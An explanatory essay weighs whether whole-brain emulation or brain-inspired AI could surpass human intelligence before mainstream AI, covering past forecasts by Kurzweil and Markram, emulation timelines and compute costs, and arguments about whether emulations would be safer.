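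Making a network more brain-like can help with specific weaknesses. In 2020, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex at the front of several image-recognition networks. The networks became much harder to fool with tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image, but one standard network lost about four percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

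A resemblance can also turn out to be unimportant. Wang and colleagues compared HRM with mouse cortex using the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances)

Activity that varies equally in four directions has a ratio of 4, and activity that varies in only one has a ratio of 1. In an untrained HRM, both modules had ratios of about 41. After training, the slow module's ratio was about 90 and the fast module's about 30. The slow module's ratio was about three times as high, close to the 2.25 times that Wang and colleagues give for higher areas of mouse cortex compared with lower ones. They suggested that this difference might help explain HRM's success but stressed that the evidence was only correlational. Jolicoeur-Martineau then got better results without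 separate modules.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a stricter standard: a model must behave like a person or animal, and its internal activity must match a brain's as closely as individual brains match one another. They acknowledge that the brain is not necessarily the upper limit of intelligence. A machine that clearly outperformed people would fail the behavioural half of their test because its behaviour would not match that of people.

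## Is the brain-based route likely to be the first to exceed human intelligence?

The brain-based route will probably not be the first to exceed human intelligence. Even people who want to emulate a human brain think emulation is decades away, while AI systems that owe little to recent neuroscience improve noticeably within months. A copied brain is likely to come first only if current AI stalls for a long time. A finding about the brain could still give engineers an idea for an otherwise ordinary AI system, though Kurzweil expected brain research to play a larger role than that.

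### The record of past forecasts

In an interview quoted by Econlib (2005), Kurzweil said that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year, and he called it "conservative" to expect effective models of the brain by the mid-2020s. That forecast failed, since nobody has such a model of a human brain.

The date of 2020 came from the press. After Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, Ganapati reported in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* that reverse-engineering the brain might be a decade away. Kurzweil replied, in a passage Myers quotes, that he had said two decades, and that he meant understanding the brain's "basic principles of operation". That puts his forecast at 2030, about four years from now. The forecast is vague, because neuroscientists arguably know some basic principles already. If it means knowing enough to build a machine that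 thinks as people do, it looks very unlikely to come true by then.

Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029. When O'Keefe (2013) asked him in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* how soon people could build a functioning artificial brain, he answered that he had "consistently said 2029". He then talked about being funny and expressing love convincingly, so he seems to have meant human-level AI in general rather than a copy of anyone's brain.

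Markram's deadline for building a human brain has passed. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quotes him as saying in 2009 that "we can do it in 10 years". According to *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), he also told his audience that if the work succeeded, a hologram would talk to them in ten years. The summary of an article by Markram (2012) was vaguer, suggesting that by 2020 digital brains might represent a single cell "or even the whole brain".

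Markram later said he had never intended to make an artificial intelligence, only a test bed for ideas about the brain, which is hard to reconcile with a talking hologram. He blamed political resistance for slowing the work. The Human Brain Project also received only €607 million of a promised €1 billion, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. But the project ended so far from a working human brain that the missing money can't explain much of the gap.

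If a machine reaches human level in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, he will deserve credit for the date, which many researchers once thought absurdly early. But it would not show that he was right about reverse-engineering the brain as the way to get there, because today's leading systems are transformers trained on huge amounts of data.

His confidence in computing power has held up better. In Ganapati's article, Modha estimated that simulating a human brain would take at least 36.8 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s) and 3.2 petabytes of memory. China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer had a peak speed above that in 2013, and Japan's Fugaku had enough memory by 2020, but researchers still did not know what to run on such machines.

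### When could someone emulate a human brain?

Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, thinks that a well-validated model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. He also allows ten extra years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which could delay a human emulation until close to 2100.

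Other recent estimates are similar. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes small-animal emulations as possible within the decade, with a project costing in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute repeats the estimate of three to eight years for zebrafish larvae and flies and says a human brain is likely a few decades away. The summary comes from Schons's own report and the institute's article describes the same work, so these are not independent opinions. People who choose to work on emulation may also be more hopeful about it than other neuroscientists.

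Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, without any one person's memories, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Such an emulation would at best match human intelligence, so exceeding it would take further work.

People working on brain emulation know that AI may overtake it. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 plan for brain emulation, gave a talk about the two technologies at a 2023 workshop. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists the talk's title as "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?"

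### How far other AI has got

In July 2026, ARC Prize verified Claude Opus 5's score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, up from about 0.5% for the best model in March. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's systems gave a silver-medal performance in 2024 by solving four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported solving five, enough for gold. These results are weaker evidence of progress in open-ended research, because puzzles and contest problems have clear answers.

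AI companies also want to automate AI research. In October 2025, Sam Altman set OpenAI the goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is only a goal, but the date is about twenty years before Schons's date for a human brain.

Forecasts for human-level AI vary widely, partly because people define it differently. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong forum memo, forecasts AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks) within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For a similar-sounding milestone, the full automation of every occupation, it gave a 50% chance by 2116.

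The researchers' dates are no earlier than Schons's late 2040s, so these forecasts don't show that everyone expects AI to get there first by a wide margin. However, his date is optimistic, whereas the researchers give even odds of success by theirs. His is also for a machine that matches an ordinary person, while theirs are for machines that beat people at everything. The researchers' forecast had also moved from 2060 to 2047 between similar surveys only a year apart.

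### If current AI stalls

Some researchers think current methods will fall short of human intelligence. LeCun has long argued that language models alone won't reach it, because they learn too little about the physical world from text. The philosopher Toby Ord points to how much computing scaling requires. On the curves OpenAI's researchers published in 2020, prediction error falls roughly with the twentieth root of the computing used, so halving the error takes about a million times as much computing (2^20).

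The best evidence that progress in language models will stall may be that they need vastly more text than a child does and tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. Neither weakness has stopped models from improving so far, but the first would matter more if developers ran short of new text to train on.

Progress could stall, but sceptics have been wrong about specific obstacles before. For example, learning unfamiliar games looked like a lasting weakness in March 2026, but much less so by September.

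Even if current methods did stall, brain research might not supply what was missing. An appendix to the LessWrong memo puts rough numbers on this. If neuroscience keeps contributing as it has recently, its average estimate is that it speeds up AI by 3%, and its most likely estimate is zero. It then considers a breakthrough that only brain research would find quickly, with a 20% chance per decade of saving five years:

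0.2 × 5 years = 1 year saved per decade, or 10%

The appendix describes that as generous. Both figures are guesses, and the author labels the appendices as the work of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

If such a breakthrough came, engineers would probably add the idea to the AI they already had, as they did with convolution, rather than wait to emulate a complete brain. The resulting machine might exceed human intelligence decades before anyone emulated a person. A full emulation would be first only if the stall lasted until at least the 2040s and nothing learned along the way was useful enough to end it.

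### What running an emulation would cost

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is mostly about what would happen if someone emulated a human brain. It estimates that the scan could cost about $4 billion, using expansion microscopy and 16,000 microscopes for a year. This assumes someone can combine the fastest existing optics with the preparation needed to see every synapse, which nobody has done.

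Running the emulation would also take a lot of computing power. A fairly detailed model needs about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s if the computer updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. Most of those updates are unnecessary because a typical neuron fires only a few times a second. Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it cuts the requirement to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, even with long-term learning included.

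After that saving, memory becomes the main limit. The computer has to store the state of every synapse, and Nvidia's H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes:

3.5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes ≈ 44,000 chips

The appendix rounds this to 40,000 and gives two cheaper cases, at $2 per chip per hour.

| Case | Synapse data | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every synapse | About 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
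| Remove some weak synapses | About 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Remove most weak synapses | About 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing that many synapses, so the two cheaper cases are speculative.

For the middle case, the memo estimates that the model could run at up to five times human speed. Each step of the model covers 100 microseconds of brain time. At five times normal speed, the computer has 20 microseconds to finish a step, and updating the neurons takes about 11. At ten times, it has only 10 microseconds, which isn't enough. Moravec imagined a far greater speed-up, of a thousandfold. More chips would help up to a point, but they would raise the cost, and at a hundred times normal speed a single exchange of messages between chips would take the whole microsecond available.

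If the emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run and thought at one to five times human speed, the equivalent of one hour of human thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000. That is 40 to 200 times the author's figure of $200 for an hour of a senior employee's time. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

Hardware will get cheaper, and chips newer than the H100, which dates from 2022, already hold more than twice as much memory. This doesn't help emulations catch up, because it makes ordinary AI cheaper too. Simplifying the emulations might help. Carlsmith's central estimate of what the brain's cognitive work requires is 300 to 1,000 times lower than the memo's figure, which means much of the biological detail may be unnecessary. Researchers would have to find out which parts to leave out, or train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. The author thinks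 imitating a few seconds of behaviour might take fairly little computation, but doubts that it would capture how a person's beliefs change over months or years.

These calculations are rough, and the author says that Claude helped extensively with them. A tenfold error would not change the conclusion that the first emulations would compete poorly with the AI of their time.

### Could AI speed up the work enough to change the order?

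AI has already made tracing neurons much faster, and it could do the same for other steps, such as fitting a model to recordings. Schons doubts that these gains will multiply across the whole process, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. If emulating a human brain would take 25 years and AI made half of the work instantaneous, the other half would still take more than 12 years.

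The memo estimates that emulating a human brain would take between 7 and 20 months if AGI arrived tomorrow and nothing went badly wrong. Researchers would first need three to twelve months to learn the rules by which neurons respond and change, partly because neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature. Testing the method on a mouse would take another two to four months, and scanning a human brain two to four more. If the team discovered after the scan that it had missed an important molecule, it would have to start again with another brain.

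It is hard for AI to make emulation arrive first, because an AI that could cut decades of brain research to a year or two would probably already exceed human researchers. AI could change the order only if narrower tools transformed neuroscience while general AI made no progress. More money could also help. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and the author accepts that spending on the scale of the AI industry would bring the date forward, but nobody seems close to spending that much.

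### Would a brain-based machine be safer?

Some people would like the brain-based route to come first, even if it probably won't. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers reasons an emulation might be safer than other AI: people would understand its abilities better, it might keep human motives, and it might improve more gradually. But he worries that researchers trying to copy a brain would learn how some of it works long before they could copy all of it, and that other engineers could use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI, by which he means AI with brain-inspired software, whatever chip it runs on. Such a machine could be powerful without having human motives, and its builders might not understand why it worked.

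Bostrom also points out that a successful emulation would not remove the danger from other AI. Someone would probably build a more capable artificial system later, so the world would face two risky transitions instead of one, although the emulations might help with the second.

Bostrom's worry about partial knowledge depends on neuroscience greatly advancing AI, and there is little recent sign of that. The memo's appendix estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. His worry also depends on the alternative being AI that people understand better, which was more plausible in 2014 than it is now, when developers can't fully explain the models they sell. But the one-day estimate is an average, and he is concerned about the rare discovery that matters a great deal.

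Schons first became interested in the subject because he hoped human-like machines would be easier to align, meaning easier to get to act as people intend. He is now less certain of this, given how fast AI is developing. The memo gives several reasons for doubt. Common drugs and small genetic differences change how people feel, remember and behave, so slightly wrong learning rules might produce an emulation that is "effectively drunk or insane". Making the emulation much more intelligent would be a bigger change than any drug. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. And if Schons is right that the first emulations will be generic, nobody could choose a trustworthy person to copy.

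A supporter could reply that an emulation would at least start with something like human values, which nobody knows how to write down. The author answers that language models have already learned much about these values from human writing, and that researchers can ask living people about them. This only partly answers the objection, because a machine can describe human values accurately without acting on them.

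The author thinks emulation would matter for safety mainly if the world agreed to stop developing other AI for long enough to finish it. An investment of $100 million now might bring emulation forward by about nine days in that case. The memo estimates the benefit by multiplying a 10% chance that emulations are useful, a 10% chance that countries can sustain a halt, a 0.3% chance that the nine days make the difference, and a reduction in existential risk of 10 percentage points if they do:

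0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 10 = 0.0003 percentage points

The author concludes that the money would probably do more good elsewhere. Every factor in the calculation is a guess, and raising each of the two 10% chances to 50% would make the result 25 times larger. The calculation also leaves out medical benefits, one of the main reasons the Allen Institute gives for the work.

Neuroscience might help make AI safe even if nobody emulates a brain. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues argue that people cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore fairly safely and cooperate, and that these abilities depend on how the brain is built and how it learns. They suggest training AI partly on brain recordings, identifying the brain's reward signals, and using neuroscientists' methods to study what happens inside artificial networks. Engineers could apply these ideas to the AI they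 are building now, whether or not the brain-based route is the first to exceed human intelligence.

People also lie, fight wars and abuse power, so copying features of the brain could reproduce bad tendencies along with good ones, and nobody yet knows how to separate them. The microprocessor study also showed that neuroscientists' methods can produce misleading results even on a system simpler than a brain. These methods may work better on artificial networks, because researchers can repeat an experiment on the same network as often as they like and change any connection to test an explanation.
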